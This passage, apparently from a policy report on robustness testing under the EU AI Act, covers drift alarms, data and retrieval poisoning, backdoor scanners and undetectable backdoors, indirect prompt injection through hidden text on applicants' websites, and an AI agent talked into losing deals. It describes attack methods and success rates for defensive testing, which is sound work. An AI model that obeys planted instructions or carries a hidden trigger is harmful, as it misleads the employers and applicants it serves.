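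The best level depends on what an alarm costs. Let $f$ be the number of false alarms a year, $c_F$ the cost of each, $\lambda$ the number of harmful drifts a year, $d$ the average delay in months, and $c_D$ the cost of each month of delay. The yearly cost is then about

$$c_F f+\lambda c_D d.$$

Suppose harmful drift occurs every two years and each month of it costs €200,000. If each alarm only leads to an investigation that takes €10,000 of an analyst's time, the lowest level, 40 errors, is cheapest. If each alarm shuts the system down at a cost of €100,000, 44 errors is cheapest. An operator can therefore use two levels, a low one for investigation and a higher one for drastic action. The operator also has to include harm to patients or applicants in $c_D$, since a company that counts only its own losses will set the alarm too high.

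Hospitals and banks can also add up small signs of change over time, so that a modest but lasting rise triggers the alarm. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) did this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* for two commercial X-ray programs in British hospitals. They wanted to catch a doubling or halving of the odds that a program reports a given finding. If a program normally reports the finding in 10% of X-rays, doubled odds mean about 18%. Each report of the finding adds $\ln(0.182/0.10)$, or about 0.60, to a running score, and each X-ray without it subtracts about 0.10. They simulated 5,000 runs without any change and set the alarm at a level that about 5% of them crossed.

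This is a good method because it makes the operator state both the change it wants to catch and the false alarms it will accept. But the 5% applies separately to each finding in each direction, so a program with ten findings, each tracked in both directions, would produce about one false alarm per study period. The method also tracks only how often a program reports each finding, and a program could report the same number of findings while getting more of them wrong. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the monitoring platform.

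An alarm level that works for one kind of monitoring won't work for another. In the supply-chain forecasts of *DriftGuard* (2026), a detector based on forecast errors needed 12 days to tell drift from normal variation, while a combination of detectors needed 4.2 days on average. A lender that waits a year for defaults gains much more from an early warning based on inputs than a sales forecaster who learns the outcome almost immediately, even if many of the changes flagged turn out to be harmless.

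### After the alarm

The first step after an alarm is to find the cause, since many alarms require a repair rather than a new model. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a score that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit history, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The bank should correct that variable. To find such causes, it has to keep its records long enough. At one of the two hospital groups that Luis and colleagues studied, the monitoring platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers could extract it.

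During the investigation, the operator may need a fallback, such as sending borderline cases to a human or returning to an earlier model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing among review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal based on the level of risk. A credit model that still ranks applicants well but underestimates everyone's risk may only need its probabilities adjusted. The operator should shut down a diagnostic system that has started to miss cancers and has no safe fallback.

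Retraining often helps, but it may not restore the original performance. Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model when the detector raised an alarm improved its predictions during the pandemic. In *DriftGuard*, severe drift raised the forecast error from 4.8% to 21.7%, and retraining reduced it only to 9.8%.

Automatic retraining after every alarm is riskier. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tests models that start afresh whenever a detector reports drift. Many false alarms made the models worse, particularly when the real drift was mild, and in some settings even correct alarms led to more errors than using no detector. Starting afresh discards useful old data. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) finds, by contrast, that accuracy can be high despite many false alarms, and that lower accuracy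 is most closely linked to missed drifts. The size of the drift may explain the disagreement, since old data are less useful after a large change. A provider should therefore compare the retrained model with the old one on recent cases before replacing the old one.

Retraining on fresh data also gives attackers another chance to poison the model. Suppose 20 of a bank's latest 2,000 records are false ones added by a dishonest broker. They would make up 0.05% of a training set of 40,000 records, but 1% if the bank responds to an alarm by training only on the latest 2,000. The broker might even cause the alarm by submitting many unusual applications, then rely on the bank to retrain in a hurry. If the broker also reports who has repaid, false reports can distort the accuracy monitor's results too. If the bank then adopts the latest data as its new reference for the PSI, later false records of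 the same kind will look normal.

The bank can limit this risk by putting new records through the same filters and provenance checks as the original training data, and repeating its poisoning tests on the retrained model. It should also compare the old and new models on recent cases whose outcomes it has verified itself, for example from its own payment records. These checks take time, so the bank needs a fallback it can run for weeks.

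## What changes when the system is built on another company's model?

The tests and repairs described so far require the provider to retrain its model, which many providers can't do. Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool that ranks job applicants by sending each CV to a general-purpose language model, which another company trained and runs. The tool's provider has never seen the training data and may learn of a change to the model only after the vendor has made it. The provider also can't test the model by poisoning the data and retraining it. The model could still be poisoned, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tested.

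What the provider can still test depends on its access to the model.

| Access | Tests the provider can run |
|---|---|
| Only through the vendor's online interface (API) | Accuracy tests, planting documents in the tool's own database, comparing versions of the model |
| A downloaded copy of the model | All of these, and searching the model's parameters for backdoors |
| A copy that the provider fine-tunes | All of these, and poisoning its own fine-tuning data and retraining |

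### Who answers for the model

Under Article 15, the provider of the recruitment tool is responsible for the whole system, including the model it bought. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) read the Act the same way in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, where they present a compliance checklist for such a tool, written with a bank. Article 15(5) also names model poisoning, so a provider can't dismiss a backdoor in the base model as the vendor's problem.

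Three other articles give the provider some help. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. The provider could use this agreement to secure advance notice of updates. However, a small company may have little bargaining power with a large vendor, and the article protects the vendor's trade secrets.

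Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation must explain what the model can and cannot do, and describe the type and origin of the training data and how the maker selected it. It does not have to include the results of any poisoning test. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. As a result, providers often have no right to documentation for the models they can download and search.

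Article 55 requires makers to protect a model against cyberattacks only if it poses systemic risk. A recruitment company that builds on a smaller model without such risk must still meet Article 15 in full, but the AI Act places no matching security duty on the model's maker. Punzi and colleagues warn that missing information may also make it hard for the employer to oversee the tool, and that it ultimately affects applicants.

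### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Typical CVs won't contain an attacker's trigger, so the provider needs another way to look for backdoors.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Research teams wrote detectors, and testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in the parameters, which was fast but worked less well on large models. Others used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. This method needs much more computing but was arguably more successful.

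In one round on language models, the four best detectors told clean and backdoored models apart perfectly, with an AUC of 100%. However, every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and was at worst about as good as random guessing. Less reliable backdoors don't always make detection much harder. In an earlier round on question answering, they lowered the AUC by less than five points for most detectors. They still matter for recruitment, because an applicant who sends the same CV to fifty employers may be satisfied with a trigger that works a third of the time.

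Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that clean models learn by accident and that detectors mistake for backdoors. These false alarms are still useful for a recruitment tool, because applicants could exploit either an accidental shortcut or a planted one. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, which leaves out the largest commercial models.

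*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of poisoned language models to memorise the data used to poison them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor.
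2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. According to AI News, it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

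Microsoft (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an API, and that it is less reliable when the backdoor leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's sampling idea, with different settings, on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The paper didn't test the full scanner, but its result suggests that a trigger based on style or meaning would be harder to find than a fixed phrase.

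Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger in the model's parameters without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It failed on eight models trained to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained. The data filters that Koh and colleagues broke also failed against attacks designed to evade them.

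### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors can't be found by any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then charges customers to learn which tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, guarantees approval.

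The first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a step that checks whether certain digits in the application are a valid signature of the rest. If they are, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to notice anything, which would mean breaking the signature scheme. Even seeing some of the doctored applications would not help the tester make a new one.

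Someone who could inspect the classifier might spot the extra step. In the second method, the company trains the model properly on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no test that finishes in a realistic time can distinguish this model from a clean one, even with full access to the parameters and the training data. The proof covers only two simple types of model and assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

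These results concern a dishonest vendor who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an outsider who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. If training on 500 poisoned examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 500 similar examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, can use the same training to build a detector for it. If the trigger follows a rule too complex for the defender to learn this way, the poisoned model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models, the defender could learn to recognise the trigger for every backdoor that worked. But the defender needs the model's parameters and examples of the trigger, which a provider usually has only after an attack has been discovered.

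According to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and Shafer, 2024), a user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs. To assess an applicant with data $x$, the user picks random numbers $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and about $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Neither query contains the trigger, but the difference is the correct answer for $x$. This works only when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, and nobody knows of one for judging job applicants.

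A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a bought model has no backdoor, and a standard cannot reasonably require a provider to prove that it has none. It could require the provider to report which scans it ran, on which version of the model, and how often those scans catch backdoors planted in a similar model as a test.

### Poisoning the documents a system looks up

The provider has much more control over the documents its tool retrieves than over the other company's model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a database for the texts closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. An attacker needs only to plant a text that the search will find and the model will rely on. In a recruitment tool, the database might include references and portfolios uploaded by applicants.

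*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this kind of attack. With five planted texts per question in a database of 2.7 million, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences, then repeated the attacks after adding more texts with the correct answer to the database. The table shows success rates on two sets of general-knowledge questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. CorruptRAG is a newer attack that can work with a single planted text, which presents the false answer as the latest information.

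| Attack | NQ | NQ with more correct texts | HotpotQA | HotpotQA with more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |

Adding correct texts helped a lot here, but the benefit depends on the attack. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a similar defence cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA from 83% to 1%, while both versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded 74% of the time. The defence also suits encyclopaedias better than recruitment, because thousands of texts may confirm a country's capital, while perhaps only one letter describes how an applicant performed in her last job.

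Published tests overstate the performance of filters that screen each document before it reaches the model. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, note that the standard code for the PoisonedRAG attack starts every planted text with the exact target question, making the text easy to spot. When they deleted the question, the search still found 93% of the planted texts, but the share that one filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

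Kumar and Sahaym also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. Twelve did not report how many clean documents the defence rejects at the setting its developers recommend. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, one defence rejected 24% of clean documents and another rejected 42%. A recruitment tool that discarded a quarter of honest references would harm more applicants than most attackers could.

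A provider can test for this kind of poisoning without access to the base model. It copies its database, plants false documents for a random sample of questions, and counts how often the answer changes in the attacker's favour. It should use several styles of poison, including texts that don't repeat the question, and report how many honest documents its filter rejects. These tests cost much less than retraining, so the provider can run more of them. Twenty retrainings without a successful attack put an upper bound of 14% on the attack's success rate. A provider can easily test 300 questions, and if the attack fails on all of them, the bound for that attack is 1%. The result holds only until the vendor changes the model.

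### When the vendor changes the model

An update to the underlying model can suddenly make a recruitment tool worse, even though the applicants and the tool's own code are the same. The effect on the employer is the same as that of drift caused by distribution shift, although the model has changed rather than the data. Monitoring the inputs with a measure such as the population stability index won't detect the problem, so the provider has to monitor the outputs.

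*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. Both versions are now out of date, but the second result shows a continuing risk for anyone who builds on a model. A recruitment tool that expects only a score could misread every answer if the model starts adding a sentence of explanation, even if the model's judgement is no worse.

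A regression test looks for such changes by running a fixed set of cases on both versions. Suppose the provider has 1,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have assessed. The old version agrees with them on 880 and the new one on 850. Looking case by case, the provider finds that 45 answers have gone from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If $b$ answers got worse and $c$ got better, the test statistic is

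$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{45-15}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 3.9.$$

A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance, so the decline is clear. If the provider had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 CVs, the same three-point drop would have given a value of just under 2. Reusing the same cases makes the test much more sensitive without extra testing.

The case-by-case comparison also reveals changes that cancel out in the overall accuracy. If 60 answers had got worse and 60 better, accuracy would be the same, but the tool would now treat 120 of 1,000 applicants differently. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the provider should run the old version twice to see how many answers change by chance. The provider should also check important groups separately, such as applicants with foreign qualifications.

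Once a vendor retires a model version, nobody outside the vendor can run it again. The provider of the high-risk system therefore needs to save the old version's answers while it still can, and to negotiate enough notice to test the replacement. Using a fixed version number helps until the retirement date. Downloading the model avoids the problem because the provider then decides when to replace it. In either case, a new version makes the earlier backdoor scans and document-poisoning tests out of date.

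### Agents

The Act fits AI agents least well. These systems take many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. A recruitment agent, for example, might search for candidates, read their websites and write to the best ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of how well agents perform, although robustness is the best of the three. One difficulty is that errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, it fails about 18% of tasks with 20 steps.

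Gardhouse and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. With newer models and better oversight, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*, where different people tried to talk it into bad deals. A good result in one workplace did not predict the result in another. A provider would have to test a recruitment agent on whole tasks, with people trying to manipulate it.

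The list of attacks in Article 15(5) is also a poor fit. A candidate could hide white text on a white background on their website, telling the agent to rank them first. The article does not name this attack, indirect prompt injection, which leaves the training data and the model unchanged. The hidden text could count as an adversarial example, but that term usually refers to an input that the model misclassifies, and here the model may read the text correctly and follow it.

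Article 9 fills part of this gap. It requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, whether or not Article 15 lists them, and prompt injection is now plainly foreseeable. The duty covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it supplies. The recruitment company can't retrain the model to ignore hidden instructions, but it can strip invisible text from web pages and require a human to approve each message. Article 9 doesn't specify how to test these measures, but the company could hide instructions in a few hundred test profiles, count how often the agent follows them, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

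## How could a pass mark be chosen?

If the recruitment agent obeys the hidden instructions in 3% of the test profiles, the company still has to decide whether 3% is acceptable. Article 9(8) requires it to decide this before the test. The company also has to decide what is acceptable when it measures attack success rates, certified accuracy or losses under distribution shift.

A regulator or standards committee could set one pass mark for every high-risk system, let each provider set its own, or prescribe a common method and set marks for each sector. Under any of these options, the mark could be a maximum permitted drop in performance from a baseline, such as the same model trained without poisoned data. The acceptance criteria for poisoning in clause 11.9 of the draft cybersecurity standard will have to use one of these options.

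### Who should set the number?

A single pass mark for all systems would be the easiest to enforce. Customers could compare any two systems, inspectors would need no knowledge of lending or radiology, and no provider could argue for a lower mark. But the same number can mean different things in different tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two image classifiers that detect disease. Researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate tampering with the images. They tested a tuberculosis classifier by training it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and using it on American ones. Both tests measured the change in AUC, so a rule that allowed a fall of five points would require the first classifier to withstand an attacker, but would only require the second to work on X-rays from another country.

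Nobody seems to propose a single numerical pass mark for all high-risk systems. The Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closest. It wants a few requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. It also wants these requirements to be clear enough to guide the choice of tests for a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues think a standard can hardly do both.

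Most current guidance leaves the pass mark to the provider, who knows the system and its customers and can set a mark without waiting for a committee. In their recruitment checklist, for example, Punzi and colleagues ask the provider what numerical threshold counts as "appropriate" robustness. But the provider also pays for the testing, and a low mark is cheaper to meet, so it has a financial incentive to set the mark low.

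Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, try to limit this freedom with a formula:

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}}=\max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}}-\delta).$$

The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest loss the provider declares tolerable, and the floor is a minimum for the field. If a provider claims 92% and tolerates a loss of two points, and the floor is 88%, the pass mark is 90%. The provider records the source of each number so that an assessor can dispute it.

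Under this formula, a provider can lower its pass mark by claiming less. If it claims 90% instead of 92%, its mark falls to 88%. Only the floor stops this, and Paul and Nandy would take the floor from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. Nobody has set a floor for poisoning or drift yet, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the thresholds currently rest on expert judgement.

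One of their case studies shows why a relative limit is useful. A company ran an advisory chatbot that looked up answers in a collection of documents, which the company rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. If the permitted rise had been two percentage points, the chatbot would have failed without anyone needing to know how many invented answers are acceptable in general.

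But the choice of baseline matters. Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one shows how much damage the attacker did, but a model that is right only 60% of the time can pass if poisoning doesn't make it worse. Comparing each update with the previous version lets small losses add up. If each yearly update may lose one percentage point, a model that starts at 92% accuracy can fall to 87% after five years without failing a test. Human performance is probably the baseline that matters most to the people affected, since an employer that drops its system will go back to human judgement. It is also the hardest to measure, because experienced managers often disagree about who deserves promotion.

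Tamponi and colleagues argue for a common method with details for each domain. General standards would define the terms and principles. Domain standards would list the disturbances that matter in a field such as medical imaging, with their causes and remedies. The provider would state which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand, then choose tests to suit the system's use, data and type of model. The standards bodies would also run a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions between official revisions.

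The Commission's standardisation request would allow this, because it permits specifications for particular domains. But Tamponi and colleagues give no numbers and say only that tolerance should be lower where risks are higher. Their plan would also take years, because work on the general robustness standard restarted only in August 2026.

Pass marks should be set by sector, because a missed cancer and a wrongly refused loan cause very different harm, while errors by two lenders cause similar harm. A sector standard could set a minimum level of performance and limit how far a system may fall below its first released version. Comparing each version with the first would stop small losses from adding up. Until such standards exist, providers will have to choose their own pass marks, and they should at least base them on the harm that errors cause.

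### The Spanish guides

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a detailed, non-binding guide to robustness for providers in this position. It developed the guide during a pilot sandbox, a programme in which companies work through the Act's requirements with the authorities. The guide tells providers to set minimum acceptable values for their robustness metrics and record them in the technical documentation, but it does not suggest any values. If a system can't keep to the provider's values, the deployer should be able to alert a human operator or shut it down.

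One of the guide's two worked cases is a system that helps the police identify false crime reports. The most serious error is to classify a true report as false, because the police then don't handle it properly. To test whether small changes in wording affect the system's classifications, the provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random, and compares the results. The guide doesn't give a pass mark for this test, so a provider that found 2% of true reports reclassified as false could not tell from it whether the system had passed.

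AESIA (2025) measures the same system by AUC in its companion guide on accuracy. According to the robustness guide, AUC may be unsuitable when one class is much rarer than the other, and false reports could well be much rarer than true ones.

The other case is a system that ranks employees for promotion. For accuracy, AESIA chooses discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. If $r_i$ is the suitability of the employee in place $i$, the usual formula is

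$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Suppose four employees deserve scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the system ranks them in the order 2, 3, 0, 1. Its gain is 4.32, which is 91% of the 4.76 for the perfect order. The provider compares the system with a simple baseline model. It also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether differences between versions are larger than chance would explain, because this test does not assume normally distributed data. None of these results measure how many people missed a promotion they deserved, so it is hard to say whether 91% is good enough.

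AESIA switches to AUC and lift for robustness. Lift compares the system with random choice. If 10% of all employees deserve promotion but 40% of those on the shortlist do, the lift is 4. The two guides use different metrics, so an employer could not subtract the loss measured under one from the accuracy declared under the other.

AESIA's procedure also makes it easy to pass eventually. The design team sets thresholds, runs the experiments, and repeats the process until the system is robust enough. After a failure, the team may revise the metrics or the experiments. That is sensible during development, but in the final test it would undermine Article 9(8)'s requirement to define thresholds in advance, because the provider could change the test after failing it.

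The promotion case includes one useful idea for a test. AESIA assumes that some employees' records will be incomplete, and has the system list everyone with less information than average so that staff can fill the gaps. A provider could delete parts of complete records and count how many people drop off the shortlist.

### Limits on fakes in biometrics

Biometrics offers the closest precedent with numerical limits, because testers already measure how often deliberate attacks succeed. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test face or fingerprint systems with fakes, such as masks, and how to report the results. The limits come from schemes built around the standard. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out the limits of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless logins. The group's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists this version as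 the active one for face checks. iBeta (2022), a test laboratory, describes a stricter limit for its Level 2 test.

| Scheme | Share of fakes that may succeed | Size of test |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, login devices, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% for each type of fake | 14 types, 15 people |
| FIDO, login devices, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% for each type | 14 types, 15 people |
| FIDO, remote face checks | 7% for each type and under 4% overall | 14 types, 15 people |
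| iBeta Level 2, fake detection only | 1% | 5 types, 750 attempts |

A poisoning test with several attacks needs both an overall limit and a limit for each type of attack, as in the face checks. If a face-check product stopped 13 types of fake completely but accepted the fourteenth half the time, its overall rate would be only 3.6%, assuming equal numbers of attempts, but it would fail the limit for each type. The overall limit is still needed to reject a product that accepts 6% of every type, which would pass the limit for each type.

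The FIDO Alliance also keeps the product's settings fixed during testing, so a vendor can't use a strict setting against fakes and a lenient one when the laboratory counts rejected genuine users. The 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 30107-3 adds a metric that combines accepted fakes with rejected genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. As with the combined score in BackdoorBench, a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on the other.

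Several of FIDO's numbers reflect what a laboratory can measure. At the higher level for remote face checks, the system must accept the wrong person less than once in 3,000 comparisons, and a note ties this figure to a test with 100 people. To pass an optional test, the system must reject fewer than 6% of genuine users in each age, gender and skin-tone group. FIDO chose 6% after simulations with about 50 people in each group, so that a group would rarely fail by chance.

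The limits have also changed with experience. A January 2018 draft allowed up to 50% of any type of fake to succeed, and up to 20% for most types. FIDO changed the limit to 7% in 2020, then introduced a lower level with a limit of 15% in 2021. A first pass mark for poisoning does not have to stay right forever if someone is responsible for revising it.

FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits, because results vary between tests and a product near a limit could fail by chance. Published results fit this. One face-verification product listed in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* accepted none of the fakes and rejected 0.14% of genuine users. Another certified product accepted 1.76% of fakes and rejected 4.40% of genuine users. Both hold the same certificate level, so a buyer needs the results as well as the certificate.

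An attacker who can try repeatedly has a higher overall chance of success than the pass mark allows for a single attempt. FIDO allows five tries in remote face checks. If a mask worked 7% of the time and each try were independent, an attacker with five tries would succeed about 30% of the time. A dishonest broker similarly gets another chance to poison a bank's model each time the bank retrains it, so a pass mark for poisoning has to account for the number of retrainings.

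### Fixed attacks, graded attackers and failure rates

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, fixes the size of attacks so that results can be compared. In its best-known ranking, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Before such rules, researchers often chose their own attacks to test defences, which made the defences hard to compare. But the limit of 8 is a convention, based on changes that people barely notice. It does not cover attacks such as a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

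If every credit-scoring provider tested with a standard poison budget of 100 false records, banks could compare the results, but the tests would not show what happens when a broker inserts 1,000. The budget in a pass mark should therefore be based on the access that real people have to the data.

Under Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, evaluators grade the effort an attacker needs by giving points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. Suppose a broker needs up to two weeks (2 points), some technical skill (3), restricted documents about the model (3), moderately difficult access (4) and an ordinary computer (0). The total of 12 falls in the second-lowest band, "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13). A product passes at a given level if evaluators find no workable attack within that level of effort.

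This method suits poisoning well, because an attack that needs only a small budget is still hard to carry out if the attacker must also know everything about the model. It also lets a standard set stricter requirements for a border-control system than for software that marks homework. However, the grades depend on the evaluators' judgement, and they can go out of date overnight if someone publishes a program that lets anyone carry out an attack that once required an expert. The EU already uses Common Criteria in a certification scheme under its Cybersecurity Act, so European laboratories know the method.

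Functional safety, the engineering of systems such as emergency brakes, starts from failure rates. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four levels. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Engineers choose the level based on how much the equipment must reduce risk.

This approach suits drift fairly well. In the earlier hospital example, harmful drift occurs every two years, and an alarm set at 44 errors takes 1.3 months on average to catch it. The hospital therefore unknowingly uses a faulty model about 5% of the time. A sector standard could limit that share, and the provider could meet the limit with either a more stable model or a faster alarm.

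A pass mark based on failure rates does not suit deliberate attacks, because failure rates assume that failures happen by chance. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one in a million ordinary applications, it will almost never make the model fail by accident, but the model will fail every time an attacker uses it. IEC 61508 itself quantifies random hardware failures but relies on prescribed development methods to prevent software faults.

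### An illustrative test plan for the promotion system

The plan below shows how a provider could derive pass marks for a system like AESIA's promotion example. All the inputs are invented. Each year, the system decides whether to shortlist each of 20,000 employees. At release, it agrees with a panel of trained reviewers 92% of the time. The provider retrains it every year on 40,000 records. These include managers' ratings, and each manager rates up to 25 people.

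*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the high-risk requirements aim to reduce risks to an acceptable level, so the calculation starts from harm. Suppose the employer, the staff representatives and the provider agree that drift may cause at most 100 extra wrong decisions a year. Out of 20,000 decisions, that is 0.5 percentage points, so accuracy may fall from 92% to as low as 91.5%.

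This mark is tolerable, but the provider can't measure it. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, with a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, it needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.92\times 0.08}+0.84\sqrt{0.915\times 0.085}}{0.92-0.915}\right)^2\approx 23{,}500$$

cases that the panel has also judged. That is more than a year's decisions. At 15 minutes a case, it would take the panel almost 5,900 hours. Testing only for a fall, and ignoring any rise, still requires about 18,500 cases.

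The provider could pool cases from several employers, though the system might drift at only one of them. A regression test comparing two versions of the model needs only about 6,300 cases to detect a difference in accuracy of half a percentage point, if one version is right and the other wrong in 2% of cases. Such a test does not help with drift, because drift changes the cases.

The plan instead adds a human check. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the extra errors, the system can make up to 400 a year without letting more than 100 through. The permitted loss rises to two points (a fall from 92% to 90%), and the provider needs only about 1,540 cases to detect it. The provider also has to test the reviewers, for example by planting errors in their files. If they caught 150 out of 200, their true rate could be as low as 69%, which would let about 124 errors a year through. The provider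 would then need a better check or a stricter limit.

| Element | Illustrative value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poison budget | 25 records, with extra tests at 5, 50 and 100 | One manager's ratings for a year; more if managers collude |
| Attack to promote one chosen employee | At most 8 successes in 300 retrainings | Shows a success rate below 5%, at 95% confidence |
| Backdoor | None that works in 59 retrainings | Gives an upper bound of 5%, at 95% confidence |
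| Permitted loss under shift | 2 points, to 90% | 400 extra errors, of which reviewers catch 300 |
| Cases for the shift test | 2,000 from the year after the training data end | Enough to tell 92% from 90% |
| Accuracy for each large group | At least 87%, with 400 cases per group | Smaller samples need a wider margin |

In the first attack, a manager wants the system to shortlist one unsuitable employee. Each retraining uses a different employee and different false records, and the attack succeeds if the poisoned model shortlists that employee when clean models would not. For the backdoor, the tester adds a trigger, such as a rare training course, to the files of 300 unsuitable employees. The backdoor succeeds if the poisoned model shortlists at least 10 percentage points more of them than clean models do.

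The 5% limit on attacks is a judgement, because nobody knows how many managers will try to cheat. A manager who tried every year for five years would have up to a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, so the employer should also have a second person check unusual ratings. Allowing eight successful attacks in the test is fairer to good systems than allowing none. A system with a true attack success rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% only about 3% of the time.

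The pass marks apply to the budget of 25 altered records. Results at the other budgets show how quickly the protection weakens as the budget grows. If each retraining takes a minute, the poisoned retrainings at all four budgets take about a day. A certificate that covered 25 altered records could replace the attack tests at that budget.

For the shift test, the provider has to show that accuracy is above 90%, just as a FIDO vendor has to show that its error rates are below the limit. If the system failed only when the test proved a decline, the provider could pass by testing very few cases. With 2,000 cases, the system has to score about 91.1% to pass. It passes about 93% of the time if its true accuracy is still 92%, a little less than half the time at 91%, and about 5% of the time if its accuracy has fallen to 90%.

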